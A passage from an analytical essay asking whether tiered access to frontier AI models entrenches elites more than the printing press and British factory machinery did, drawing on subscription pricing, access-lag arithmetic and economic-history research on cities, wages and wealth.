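# Does tiered access to frontier AI entrench elites more than the printing press, industrialization and computing did?

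## What tiered access is, and how to tell whether it entrenches an elite

Tiered access to artificial intelligence gives different groups of people AI models of different strength, at different times or in different amounts. In late 2026 there were roughly five levels. Free users of ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, had GPT-6, which began to reach every tier on 8 October, according to Moon's *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, added limited use of GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI's most capable line of models, Jordan News reported in *Astra Arrives on ChatGPT Plus*. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* listed plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month, and only the $500 plan included the fastest version of Astra. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from the rival company Anthropic, set out how approved organizations could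 apply for a version of its top model with looser safeguards on cybersecurity and biology than the public one. The companies' own staff had the most access, testing capabilities that, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, "the rest of the world can only read about."

Nearly all ChatGPT users are on the free tier. In mid-2026 Axios reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers, or about one subscriber for every eighteen users.

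An elite is a small group that holds a disproportionate share of wealth, status or political power. The worry about tiered access is that people already in an elite will reach the top tier first and use what it offers to keep their position. Printed books, factory machines and computers also reached some people long before others, so they are a useful comparison.

### The basic terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set them by training, in which computers adjust the numbers repeatedly until the program predicts its training text well. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. The companies with the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or an API, which lets other people's software send requests to the model. Some developers publish the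 weights instead. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run these open-weight models, and the developer cannot take them back.

Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and companies charge by the token. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the newest version of its top public model. At those rates, a request with a 100,000-token document and a 5,000-token reply costs $1, with 80 cents for the input and 20 cents for the output. Companies need computing capacity, or compute, both to train models and to run them. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) points out that only a few large firms can afford to train the strongest models. Running a model costs far less than training it, but the cost rises with the length and difficulty of the task.

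Length matters most for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. A chatbot answers a question about flights, while an agent searches for flights, compares them, fills in the form and pays. The agent uses tokens at each step, so forty steps the size of the request above would cost $40. Sharp and colleagues say that agents act as delegates rather than tools, which is one reason to suspect that AI might not follow the pattern of earlier technologies.

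### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp and colleagues sort unequal access to agents along three dimensions, and the same three fit AI models in general.

Availability is whether a person can use the system at all. Formal availability depends on whether a company offers the system in the person's country, whether the law permits it, and whether the necessary infrastructure exists. Practical availability depends on whether the person can afford the system, speaks a language it handles well, and knows how to use it. Axios reported that nearly half of American adults use AI chatbots, but most commonly for basic information search, which search engines have offered for two decades.

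Quality is how good the system is once a person has it. Sharp and colleagues divide it into the model's knowledge and reasoning, its speed, its reliability, its ability to operate external software and databases, and its disposition, meaning tendencies such as how hard it bargains. A system can be strong in one of these and weak in another. For example, a cheap model may reason nearly as well as an expensive one but lack the connections it needs to act on its conclusions.

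Quantity is how much of the system a person can use. Sharp and colleagues measure it by the number of agents, since someone with fifty agents can try fifty approaches to a problem at once. Subscription plans mostly measure it in messages or tokens, which is roughly equivalent because every working agent uses tokens.

AI companies' plans differ in both the quality and the quantity of access they offer. In Anthropic's table of plans, quality differs because free users get two lighter models, Sonnet and Haiku, but neither of the two stronger ones, Opus and Fable. Quantity differs because the Max and Ultra plans allow five and ten times the weekly use of the cheaper Pro plan. Access to the strongest public models varies in both ways. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Pro subscribers pay for Fable by the amount they use, while Max and Ultra subscribers may use up to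 half their weekly allowance on it. Subscribers may also have to choose between quality and quantity within a single plan. For its tools for longer tasks, OpenAI estimates that a Plus subscriber can send between 5 and 45 messages in five hours to GPT-6 Astra, or between 350 and 3,000 to the economical GPT-6 Luna, so choosing the weaker model allows nearly seventy times as many messages. Buying more use does not always bring access to better models, since OpenAI's credits pay only for extra use of models that a customer's plan already includes.

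A gap in access can close on one dimension while it opens on another. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* (2026), OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats in August and in the same round gave Plus and Pro subscribers a new option with more reliable answers. By message count alone, free and paid users would have looked equal. Quantity can also partly substitute for quality. Sharp and colleagues cite experiments in which several limited agents beat a single more advanced one, especially when the agents drew on different models and tools. When the agents were too alike, their work overlapped and adding more of them helped little.

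### A wider gap and a lasting elite

People often confuse whether a new technology widens the gap between top and bottom with whether it entrenches an elite. A technology entrenches an elite if it helps the same people, families, firms or states keep the top positions for longer than they otherwise would.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between them. Suppose a port has 100 trading firms, the ten largest earn five times as much as an ordinary firm, and a faster kind of ship appears. In one version, anyone can hire the new ship by the voyage. Some small traders take the risk and a few grow rich, while several old firms that kept their old ships go bankrupt. Thirty years later, the ten largest firms earn twenty times as much as an ordinary one, but only two of them were among the original ten, so the gap has quadrupled even though most of the elite is new.

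In the other version, the ten largest firms control the harbour council, which licenses the new ship only to its own members. Freight gets cheaper for everyone and trade prospers. Thirty years later, the ten largest firms earn only four times as much as an ordinary one, and nine of them were among the original ten. The earnings gap has narrowed, but the hierarchy has become entrenched. If the top ten were drawn by lot, they would include one of the original ten on average.

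Incomes at two dates are enough to measure how an income gap changed. To measure entrenchment, researchers must track who belongs to the elite at each date and know how quickly its membership changed before the technology arrived, because immobility that predates the technology can't be attributed to it.

Writing on AI can easily confuse a gap in access with a lasting elite. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, cites reports that richer people in richer areas use AI more. He warns that if this continues, the United States may become a "tokenocracy," in which justice, opportunity and self-government flow toward whoever has the largest AI budget. The reports are evidence of a gap, but they don't show whether the people with the largest budgets now will still have them in 2040. Wheeler, in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, warns that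 falling prices alone will not close the divide in access. He may well be right, but the people at the top could still change quickly even if the divide persists.

A gap can lead to entrenchment. Frazier's example is the eviction court, where landlords hire lawyers, tenants do not, and landlords win. If the side with lawyers also gets the better AI, it wins more often, and each win pays for the next case. This mechanism needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that a gap exists.

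### Five tests

The same five things can be checked for the printing press, factory machinery, computing and AI: what access cost, how long later users waited for it, who could withhold it, whether newcomers displaced incumbents, and whether the advantage compounded.

The cost of a technology is best judged against the income of someone outside the elite, and it includes whatever else that person must buy or learn to use the technology. ChatGPT Plus costs $240 a year and the most expensive Pro plan costs $6,000, and either price might be trivial or prohibitive for a small business, depending on its income. An open-weight model is free to download, but as Sharp and colleagues observe, the user then has to supply the compute and the engineering skill, and rich organizations have more of both.

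The access lag is the time between a capability reaching its first users and reaching most people. It can last decades. According to Axios, nearly 90 percent of American urban homes had electricity in 1930, compared with roughly 10 percent of farms, and the gap closed only after years of federal loans. The lag can also be very short. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations and promised it to paying subscribers within days, but not to free users.

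What a lag is worth depends on how fast the technology improves. Suppose that capability doubles every $D$ months, and that the leaders start from a level $C_0$. After $t$ months they have

$$C_{\text{lead}} = C_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

A group that gets everything $L$ months late has what the leaders had $L$ months earlier:

$$C_{\text{late}} = C_0 \cdot 2^{(t-L)/D}$$

Divide the first by the second, and both the starting level and the date drop out:

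$$\frac{C_{\text{lead}}}{C_{\text{late}}} = 2^{L/D}$$

If latecomers lag the leaders by 12 months and the doubling time is 12 months, the leaders are ahead by a factor of 2. If the doubling time falls to 4 months and the lag stays the same, the lag spans three doublings and the leaders are ahead by a factor of 8. Keeping the lead at a factor of 2 would require cutting the lag to 4 months too. With a lag of one week, the leaders are ahead by about 4 percent even if the doubling time is 4 months. Once a technology stops improving, latecomers catch up completely when they get it. For example, a farm that joined the grid in 1945 drew the same current as a city house that had joined in 1920.

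These numbers are illustrative. Capability has no single unit, so there is no agreed sense in which one model is eight times as capable as another. Any single figure has to be constructed. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compiles economic statistics, measures model quality with a weighted index of common benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), and different weights would give a different index. An eightfold lead in capability also doesn't mean eight times the income or influence. A weaker model may be good enough for routine letters, in which case the lead adds nothing. In a contest with a single winner, such as a patent race or an auction, a lead of 4 percent might decide the outcome.

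A gatekeeper can withhold access even from people who can afford it. With AI, the gatekeeper may be a company or a government. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes both Anthropic and OpenAI reserving their least restricted models for users they have vetted. In June 2026, American export controls took Anthropic's top public model offline worldwide for nearly three weeks, Axios reported. Companies also often restrict access in smaller ways. On 19 July, Anthropic ended a promotion that had included the same model in cheaper subscriptions, and Pro users who wanted to keep it had to pay by use or move to a more expensive plan. If several gatekeepers compete, rather than one controlling the supply, a customer turned away by one can try another.

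Elite turnover, the replacement of those at the top by newcomers, is the only direct measure of entrenchment among the five. Cost, lag and control describe conditions that make entrenchment more or less likely. Turnover has to be measured more than once, because a technology can bring down one elite and then protect the next. The result also depends on whether one counts firms, owners or families. A firm may hold its rank for a century while its owners change several times, and a family may stay rich by selling its firm. Where good records survive, historians can follow names for generations, but ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so any verdict on turnover under AI is partly a forecast.

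An advantage compounds when it helps its holder gain a larger one. A firm with a one-off lead of 20 percent over an otherwise equal rival is still 20 percent ahead ten years later. If the lead lets it outgrow the rival by 20 percent every year, it is about six times as large as the rival after ten years. Sharp and colleagues describe one way this could happen with agents: a dominant firm uses its private data to build better agents, which attract more users, who generate more data. They also describe how cheap, capable agents could instead let a start-up do work that once took a large staff. In the lag formula, compounding would appear as a growing $L$. If the doubling time is 6 months and leaders use their stronger models to stretch the lag from 12 months to 18, their lead grows from a factor of 4 to a factor of 8, even though the technology improves at the same pace.

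## The printing press in Europe, 1450 to 1700

Until the mid-fifteenth century, a European who wanted a book usually had to pay someone to copy it by hand. Copying typically made up two-thirds of the cost, and cheaper books were harder to read because scribes wrote less legibly when they hurried. Around 1450, Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany. A printer could arrange the letters into a page, print as many copies as he could sell, then break up the page and reuse the letters.

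Book prices fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, according to earlier historians' estimates collected in Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011). Those historians thought that prices then levelled off, falling by only about another half over the next three centuries. Newer evidence, reported by Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold in an article for the London School of Economics, points to a longer decline of 2.4 percent a year for more than a century. At that rate, prices halve about every 29 years ($\ln 2 / 0.024 \approx 29$) and fall by 70 percent in fifty years, which fits the older estimate for 1500.

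The newer series rests on more than 1,600 recorded sales. Over 800 of them come from Hernando Colón, a son of Christopher Columbus, who bought books in 41 European cities between 1512 and 1539 and noted the price and exchange rate each time. Part of the decline came from changes in the books themselves, such as smaller formats. For comparable books, prices fell by about 1.7 percent a year, halving roughly every 41 years.

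For people outside the elite, the price of books relative to wages matters most. Dittmar (2019) estimates in a preliminary draft, *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, that 200 pages cost an unskilled labourer close to 100 days' pay in the 1460s and less than one day's pay by 1600. A labourer who could afford a book also had to be able to read it, and almost three-quarters of the books printed before 1501 were in Latin. Works in local languages became common only during the following century.

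### A trade secret and the growth of cities

Owning a press was much harder than buying a book. To cast durable type, a printer needed a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and the men who knew the recipe kept it secret. When one of Gutenberg's partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to take the press apart before the heirs could get it. For fifty years, nearly all the printers who set up shop across Europe were Germans who had trained in Mainz or learned from someone who had. The first known manual on casting type did not appear until 1540. A full set of equipment cost 4 to 10 years of a craftsman's wages, so most printers needed a backer.

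According to Dittmar, 205 of some 1,800 European cities had a press by 1500, and 40 of the 100 largest still had none. Readers in cities without a press paid more and had less choice, because books were heavy to transport and damp ruined them. Carrying books about 360 kilometres between Lyon and Poitiers added a fifth to their price. In the early 1500s Thomas Platter, a poor Swiss boy who later became a printer, attended a school where nine teachers lectured at once in one room. None of the teachers had a printed book, so they dictated the texts and the pupils wrote them down.

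Dittmar used the secrecy around printing to study how the press affected cities. He matched population figures for places that had at least 5,000 inhabitants at some point between 1000 and 1800 with catalogues of early printed books and printing towns. In the century before printing spread, the cities that would adopt it early grew no faster than others. Between 1500 and 1600, they grew about 20 percentage points more than similar cities without a press.

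That comparison might mislead, because printers looked for customers and may have picked cities that were about to boom anyway. Dittmar therefore used distance from Mainz. Printing was a secret technique that spread with the people who knew it, so cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early. Yet before 1500, distance from Mainz had no reliable relation to a city's growth or size, or to whether it had a university. If cities nearer Mainz grew faster after 1500, the press is the most likely reason. Using this method, Dittmar estimates the growth advantage at 78 percentage points. He found no reliable effect when he repeated the exercise with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg. He sums up the result as 60 percent faster growth for cities with a press.

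The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the margin of error around the 78-point estimate runs from almost zero to more than 200 points. The gains were also concentrated in ports, where merchants could use printed manuals on arithmetic and bookkeeping. Among inland cities, the advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Presses were not distributed at random, either. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini found in *A time to print, a time to reform* that towns with mechanical clocks were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500. This looks like compounding, in which towns that were ahead in one technology got the next one sooner.

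City growth is also a poor guide to hierarchy within a city. A city's population could double whether the same thirty families kept running its council or thirty new ones replaced them. Population figures are a slightly better guide to the ranking of cities. The early adopters were 30 percent of the cities with records for 1500, but they held 58 percent of the urban population. Big cities usually grew more slowly than small ones in this period, so the press may have helped some of them stay big.

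### Competition and the Reformation

The press widened access most in cities with several printers. Printing was too new for the guilds to regulate, and in most places anyone with the skill and the money could start. Dittmar and Seabold found that when another firm entered a city's market, book prices fell by 25 percent, and by more when the new firm broke a monopoly. Printers who could no longer charge high prices looked for new things to sell.

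One of those things was religious dissent. In 1517 the German friar Martin Luther circulated his criticisms of the Catholic Church, which until then had largely controlled what western Christians could learn about doctrine. Luther's publications sold over 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520, according to *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2011), an early draft of a later article. Most Germans could not read, and literacy probably stayed below 30 percent even in sophisticated towns, so many people heard the pamphlets read aloud in inns and markets. Before the press, critics such as Jan Hus had raised similar complaints, and the Church had suppressed them.

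Dittmar and Seabold traced the spread of Protestant ideas by classifying the long titles of religious books as more Protestant or more Catholic in their language. They found that Protestant ideas spread further in cities where several printers had been competing just before 1517, and that these cities were more likely to pass laws committing them to public schooling and poor relief. The pattern held when they looked only at changes in the number of local printers caused by chance events. Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, used distance from Mainz, as Dittmar had, and found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

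The Church was one of the printers' best early customers, ordering liturgical books and the indulgences that Luther would attack. It lost its monopoly on doctrine despite its good access to the press, because its critics could hire printers too. It is the clearest case of an early modern European elite that the press weakened.

### Rulers who tried to control the press

In 1521 an imperial assembly at Worms banned Luther's works throughout the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of states that covered most of German-speaking Europe. The ban failed because princes and self-governing cities held much of the real power. Luther's own prince hid him, and a printer who faced a ban in one city could work in another.

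England had a single crown, and only 3 of the 165 English cities in Dittmar's data had a press by 1500, compared with 40 of 245 in Germany. In 1557 the Crown chartered the Stationers' Company, a guild of London printers and booksellers, which gained a near monopoly on printing and the power to seize illegal books. A decree of 1586 confined printing to London, apart from one press each in Oxford and Cambridge. The Licensing Act of 1662 required official approval before publication and capped the number of master printers at twenty. Parliament let the system lapse in 1695.

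The arrangement gave the Crown a means of censorship and protected established printers from newcomers. If competition lowered book prices in England as it did elsewhere, the arrangement also made books more expensive for readers.

The Ottoman Empire, which ruled Turkey, the Balkans and much of the Arab world, is the most disputed case. Jewish immigrants set up a Hebrew press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians followed in the 1560s. But the first officially approved press for Ottoman Turkish, which used the Arabic script, opened only in the late 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Printing skills were available in Istanbul all along, so ignorance can't explain the delay.

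Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, blame the sultans' need for legitimacy. Muslim scholars taught people that the sultan had a right to rule, which made taxes easier to collect. Their authority rested on teaching in person, with a student reciting a text to his teacher until the teacher was satisfied. Cheap books would have let people learn without them. In the model that Coşgel and colleagues build, a ruler's revenue is

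$$R(\theta) = \beta_0 S_0\,\theta\,e^{\gamma\theta}$$

Here $S_0$ is what the population produces beyond its needs without the new technology, and $\beta_0$ is the share that the ruler would ordinarily collect. The variable $\theta$ measures how freely people may use the technology, from 1 for a complete ban up to some maximum. The exponent $\gamma$ is negative if the technology undermines the ruler's legitimacy. In that case, revenue rises with $\theta$ only while $1 + \gamma\theta$ is positive, so the ruler does best to stop at $\theta = -1/\gamma$.

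Suppose that unrestricted printing would triple output, so the maximum $\theta$ is 3, and that $\gamma$ is $-0.5$. In units of $\beta_0 S_0$, the ruler collects 0.61 under a ban, 0.74 at $\theta = 2$ and 0.67 with no restrictions. He therefore allows printing only up to $\theta = 2$, although his subjects would produce more without the limit. If $\gamma$ is below $-1$, his revenue falls as soon as he allows any printing, so he bans it outright.

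The same reasoning explains why the Ottomans quickly adopted gunpowder, which strengthened the army that enforced the sultan's rule. Coşgel and colleagues argue that European kings had less to fear from the press because, more than a century before Gutenberg, they had come to rely less on the Church for legitimacy. On this account, the sultans relented on printing in the eighteenth century, once local notables had become another source of support.

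The explanation requires a ban, and the evidence for one is thin. Historians often cite a 1485 edict that supposedly forbade printing in Ottoman Turkish, but nobody has found it, as Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge. They rely on indirect signs, such as the wording of the later permission, which describes unveiling printing "like a bride". Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces the story of the ban to early modern Europeans. Ottoman writers took it up in the nineteenth century, and twentieth-century historians made it standard. In her own summary, in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, she argues that the surviving sources do not support a ban. She also objects to asking why the Ottomans failed to print, because the question assumes that they should have followed Europe.

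The slow growth of printing after the sultan permitted it is also evidence that the ban does not fully explain the delay. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, the sultan listed ten benefits of printing in his 1727 decree and expected books to multiply, yet printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest only in the nineteenth century. If the ban alone had been holding back eager readers, books should have multiplied soon after it ended. Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge that Ottoman literacy and wages were low, which would have kept demand small whatever the sultan's policy. So the Ottoman Empire may not be an example of a ruler keeping a technology from people who wanted it.

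### Who gained, and who stayed on top

Merchants, lawyers, doctors, officials and better-off artisans bought most of the early books, and printing helped their careers. The first printed mathematics text, published in Treviso, Italy, in 1478, taught commercial arithmetic. In 1494 Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping, which people had until then learned from someone who knew it. Dittmar and Seabold found that more people achieved notable success in commercial and professional careers where more printers competed to sell business books. A few people rose a long way. Thomas Platter made ropes in Zurich to pay for his books, taught himself Hebrew and Greek, and died a wealthy schoolmaster and printer.

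At the same time, printing widened the pay gap between the most educated people and everyone else. Dittmar gathered about 8,000 salary records from Italian universities between 1400 and 1599. Before the press reached Italy in the late 1460s, the median professor earned about as much as a skilled worker. Afterwards he earned twice as much as a skilled worker, while the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers hardly changed. Science professors gained most, and individual professors got large raises after publishing scientific work.

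Authors earned little from sales, because rival printers copied successful books freely. But print could make a scholar famous across Europe, and universities and princes bid for famous scholars. The evidence on professors' pay is weaker than the evidence on cities. The main Italian university towns all got presses at about the same time, so Dittmar can compare pay before and after printing but not between towns with and without it. The records also don't include professors' family backgrounds, so they can show a gap in pay but not whether a closed group held the posts.

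Wealth was becoming more concentrated too, at least in Italy. *The rich in historical perspective* (Alfani, 2016) uses property tax records to estimate the share of wealth owned by the richest tenth of households. Between 1500 and 1700, that share rose from 54 to 73 percent in the Florentine State, around Florence, and from 47 to 60 percent in the Sabaudian State, around Turin. The records leave out most feudal land and people with no property, though where Alfani could check, adding the propertyless barely changed his count of the rich.

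The press probably wasn't the main cause of rising inequality in Italy. By 1500, presses had spread about equally in Italy and the southern Low Countries (roughly modern Belgium), reaching 14 percent and 13 percent of cities. If printing drove inequality, inequality should have risen in both regions. But in the cities of the southern Low Countries, the top tenth had about 36 percent of income in both 1550 and 1700. Alfani estimated income there from house rents, so the levels aren't comparable with Italian wealth, but the trends are.

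War and taxation are better candidates, at least for Germany. Schaff (2022), in *Exploring the Political Economy Causes of Inequality in Preindustrial Germany (c. 1400-1800)*, found that wars raised inequality because town governments paid for them with taxes that fell hardest on the poor. He also found that the Reformation, which broke the Church's monopoly, left the poorest relatively poorer. Protestant towns spent more on poor relief but restricted who could receive it.

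Schaff's most direct evidence on elites comes from Nördlingen, a self-governing German city. He matched about 27,000 records of personal wealth to records of who held political office between 1585 and 1700. Officeholders grew much richer only after they took office, and they used the crisis of the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) to enrich themselves further. Their control of the city government kept widening their advantage a century or more after printing had spread through Germany.

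Newcomers joined the rich. Alfani describes a 1613 census in which the wealthiest households of several towns near Turin included lawyers, doctors and merchants alongside nobles, and in one town the richest man was an innkeeper who also collected taxes. Many of these people then bought their way into the old elite. In 1618 the Duke of Savoy, who needed cash after a war, created many fiefs and sold the titles to them. But Alfani could rarely follow the same households over time, so he can estimate how much the rich owned but not how often newcomers replaced them.

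A Florentine tax survey of 1427 recorded family names. Economists compared these with the city's tax records for 2011 and found that the top earners had surnames that were already near the top in 1427, according to The World's *What happens to wealth over time in a place like Florence, Italy?* (2016). The link is weak for earnings. Barone and Mocetti (2020) put the long-run elasticity at about 0.04, which means that people whose ancestors earned twice as much as others in 1427 earn about 3 percent more today. The link is stronger for wealth, and some surnames also kept recurring in certain elite occupations. This comparison can't show whether printing slowed or hastened the turnover of Florence's leading families, because it doesn't measure how quickly they rose and fell in the generations just before and after the city got its first press in 1471.

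## Factory machinery in Britain, 1760 to 1914

Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795, according to figures in Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). A spinner at a wheel made one thread at a time. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from the 1760s, let one person spin many threads by turning a handle. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, drew out the cotton with rollers and ran on water power. Samuel Crompton's mule combined the two designs around 1780. Weaving, which turns yarn into cloth, stayed a hand trade for another generation, until water and steam could drive looms well enough for one worker to mind two at once.

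A reader could get most of what the printing press offered by buying a book. Spinning machinery gave customers cheaper clothes and workers a wage, but the profits went to its owners, so the kind of access that matters for an elite was ownership of capital.

Some workers could afford a spinning jenny. A 24-spindle model cost about 70 shillings, compared with about a shilling for a spinning wheel, and it fitted into a cottage. The water frame needed a mill, and in the 1780s a mill of Arkwright's type with 1,000 spindles cost around £3,000. That was nearly 58 years' pay for a handloom weaver at the 1806 wage of about £1 a week. Cotton spinners complained to Parliament in 1780 that jennies were in the hands of the poor and the patent machines "generally in the Hands of the Rich". Some small manufacturers rented a floor and a share of the power in someone else's mill, but they still had to buy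 machines and pay their workers.

### Patents and export bans

Patent fees made it hard for inventors without money to protect their inventions. Before 1852, a patent for England alone cost £100 to £120, and adding Scotland and Ireland could bring the total to about £350. For a weaver earning £1 a week, that was between two and seven years' pay. The reform of 1852 cut the initial fee to £25 for the whole United Kingdom, with another £150 due over the following seven years.

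A patent could still make a newcomer rich. Arkwright, a tailor's son who had worked as a barber, became one of the richest manufacturers in the country, while Crompton never patented his spinning mule and died poor. But a court cancelled Arkwright's main patents in 1785, and after that anyone with enough capital could copy his machines.

Parliament also tried to keep the technology inside Britain. From 1718 it punished people who recruited skilled artisans to work abroad, and later laws banned the export of textile tools and machines. It let artisans leave freely from 1824, began licensing some machinery exports in 1825 and lifted the remaining ban in 1843. Like modern controls on AI exports, the laws were meant to hold back foreign rivals, and people evaded them. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a mill owned by Arkwright's partner, left England secretly in 1789 and had Arkwright-style machines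 running in Rhode Island the next year, about two decades after Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill.

The bans probably explain only part of the delay elsewhere. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) argues that British wages were unusually high relative to the cost of machinery, so a jenny paid for itself in England in 1770 but not in countries where labour was cheap. Mechanical spinning spread to continental Europe when later improvements made it profitable there. The Ottoman delay in printing raised the same difficulty, since it can be hard to distinguish the effects of weak demand from those of a legal ban.

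### The handloom weavers

Machine spinning at first made hand weavers rich by the standards of working people, because the mills produced large amounts of cheap yarn that needed weaving. Between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver might earn 40 shillings working four days a week at home. The trade was easy to learn and a handloom was cheap, so thousands joined, including former spinners. Britain had about 108,000 handloom weavers in 1788 and 240,000 in 1820, when they made up a tenth of the male workforce.

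Manufacturers had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. Handloom weavers' average earnings fell from 240 pence (20 shillings) a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. They earned twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806 but over a fifth less by 1820.

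Weavers were paid by the piece and their output varied, and those who testified to Parliament in the 1830s had reason to exaggerate their hardship. But the official evidence fits the wage series. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income would buy 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825, averaging flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

Few weavers left the trade while this was happening. Some disliked factory discipline, but Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the lack of other work. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, no other industry was booming, and spinning was already mechanized. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book in which he said he had changed his mind.

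The weavers had never been an elite, so their ruin is evidence of a widening gap rather than of entrenchment. But it shows that early access gave them little protection. They were among the first to profit from mechanized spinning, and they lost the gains within a generation because other people owned the next machine.

### Engels' pause

Wages across the whole economy did better than the weavers', though not by much at first. According to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), output per British worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage, meaning what wages could buy, rose by only 12 percent. Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Yearly profit rose from about 10 percent of the value of the capital stock in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the mid-nineteenth. From 1840 to 1900, real wages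 grew faster than output per worker, by 123 percent compared with 90 percent.

Allen explains both halves with one mechanism. After 1800, new technology raised productivity faster than before, but using it required more capital, including houses and streets for the workers who moved to the mill towns. Employers could not easily use more labour in place of capital. Allen estimates that a 10 percent change in the relative price of the two changed the proportions employers used by only about 2 percent. Capital was therefore scarce, its owners could charge more for it, and profits took a growing share of national income.

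Those profits eventually ended the scarcity. Workers on average saved nothing, so landowners and capitalists did all the saving. Allen estimates that investment $I$ was related to national income $Y$ by

$$\frac{I}{Y} = 0.138\,\phi_T + 0.196\,\phi_K$$

where $\phi_T$ is the share of income going to landowners as rent and $\phi_K$ the share going to capital as profit. In his figures for the 1770s, each share was about 22 percent, which gives an investment rate of about 7 percent. By the 1850s rent had fallen to 10.5 percent of income and profit had risen to 42 percent, which gives nearly 10 percent. No one had become thriftier. The income had moved to people who saved more of it. Around mid-century the capital stock caught up with the new technology, and from then on wages rose along with output.

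Population growth mattered as well, because every additional worker needed housing and equipment. When Allen ran his model without the population boom, the pause disappeared. But the population kept growing quickly after 1860 while wages rose, so population growth alone can't have caused the pause.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, replied that there was no large shift from labour to capital. Some of the disagreement is about the data. Crafts recalculated the growth in output per worker from 1780 to 1840 as 39 percent, and a newer set of national accounts gives almost the same figure. The more important disagreement is about which prices to use. Anyone asking how well workers lived should divide their wages by the cost of what they bought, mostly food and rent. To find labour's share of national income, one should instead divide wages by the price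 of what the country produced, which included cotton cloth that was getting rapidly cheaper:

$$\text{labour's share} = \frac{w/p}{Y/L}$$

Here $w$ is the money wage, $p$ the average price of national output, and $Y/L$ output per worker. Labour's share was 61 percent in 1770. By 1840, output per worker had risen by 43.9 percent and wages measured against output prices by 39.8 percent, so labour's share was $61 \times 139.8/143.9$, or about 59 percent. Measured against the cost of living, wages rose by only 27.1 percent. Using that figure instead would give 54 percent and make it look as though capital had taken much more from labour than it had.

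Crafts's measure of labour's share is better than Allen's because it uses suitable annual price data, which did not exist when Allen wrote. Crafts puts the share at 60 percent in 1860, compared with Allen's 44 percent. But he agrees with Allen that what workers could buy grew more slowly than output until about 1850. How much more slowly depends on the wage series. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) used payments to workers hired by the year and concluded that estimates from day wages understate incomes in the Industrial Revolution. Their series has real earnings rising 35 percent between 1780 and 1840, compared with 12 percent in the series Allen quoted.

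According to Crafts's reply, profits rose from 17 to 31 percent of national income between 1770 and 1860, while land rents fell from 22 to 8.5 percent. Crafts calls this a redistribution between "vieux riche and nouveau riche", old money and new.

### Landowners and manufacturers

Income can move from land to industry without changing which families are richest, if landowners invest in industry or industrialists buy land. Historians have to use records of personal wealth to see whether the richest families changed.

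Lindert (1986), in *Unequal English Wealth since 1670*, used probate records, which officials made when a dead person's property passed to the heirs. Only about a fifth of household heads who died left such a record, so he weighted each one by how many living people of the same sex, age, region and occupation it represented, then added estimates of real estate and debts. He found that the richest 1 percent of households owned 44 percent of net wealth in 1740 and 61 percent in 1875. The share of the richest 5 percent stayed at about 74 percent, so the top 1 percent gained mostly at the expense of the next 4 percent.

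That 74 percent stayed stable because two large changes largely offset each other. Property other than real estate became much more unequally distributed. On average, someone in the top 1 percent owned 32 times as much of it as someone in the bottom 95 percent in 1740, and 106 times as much in 1875. But real estate, most of which belonged to a few people, shrank as a share of all wealth. Lindert calculated that if real estate had stayed at its 1875 share throughout, the wealth share of the richest 5 percent of adults would have risen by about 6 percentage points between 1740 and 1875, instead of falling by about 3.

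Lindert's lowest and highest estimates of the top 1 percent's share of wealth in 1875 are roughly 30 and 65 percent. He also changed his view of the timing. In a later survey, Lindert (2000) thought that if industrialization raised British inequality, it most likely did so between 1740 and 1810, before most factories opened. Evidence from Germany links inequality to machinery more directly. *Industrialization, returns, inequality* (Albers, Kersting and Stieglitz 2023) compares Prussian counties and finds that industrialization raised both the richest 1 percent's share of wealth and the inequality among the largest fortunes.

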